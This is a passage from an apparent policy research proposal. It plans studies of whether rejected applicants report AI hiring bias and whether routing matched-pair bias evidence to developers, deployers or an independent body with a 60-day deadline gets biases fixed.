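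Detecting a difference between reporting rates of 5% and 6% would require about 8,100 rejected applicants per form. With more applicants, researchers could also see whether some groups, such as Black applicants, are especially reluctant to report to the employer that rejected them. Pooled reports are hard to interpret without knowing this.

A second stage would test whether reports lead to fixes. Researchers would use matched-pair tests to find one clear bias in each of about 110 AI products. They would then randomly assign the evidence for each product to go to the developer, a deployer, or an independent body that would forward it to the developer with a 60-day deadline and publish the developer's answer. They would repeat the tests six months later. With about 36 products in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group fixed 20% of biases and another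 fixed 50%.

Legislators would have a good reason to fund the independent body, and to write the deadline into law, if it got many more biases fixed than private reports to the developer do. If it got no more fixed, the reason to fund it would be its ability to find patterns.
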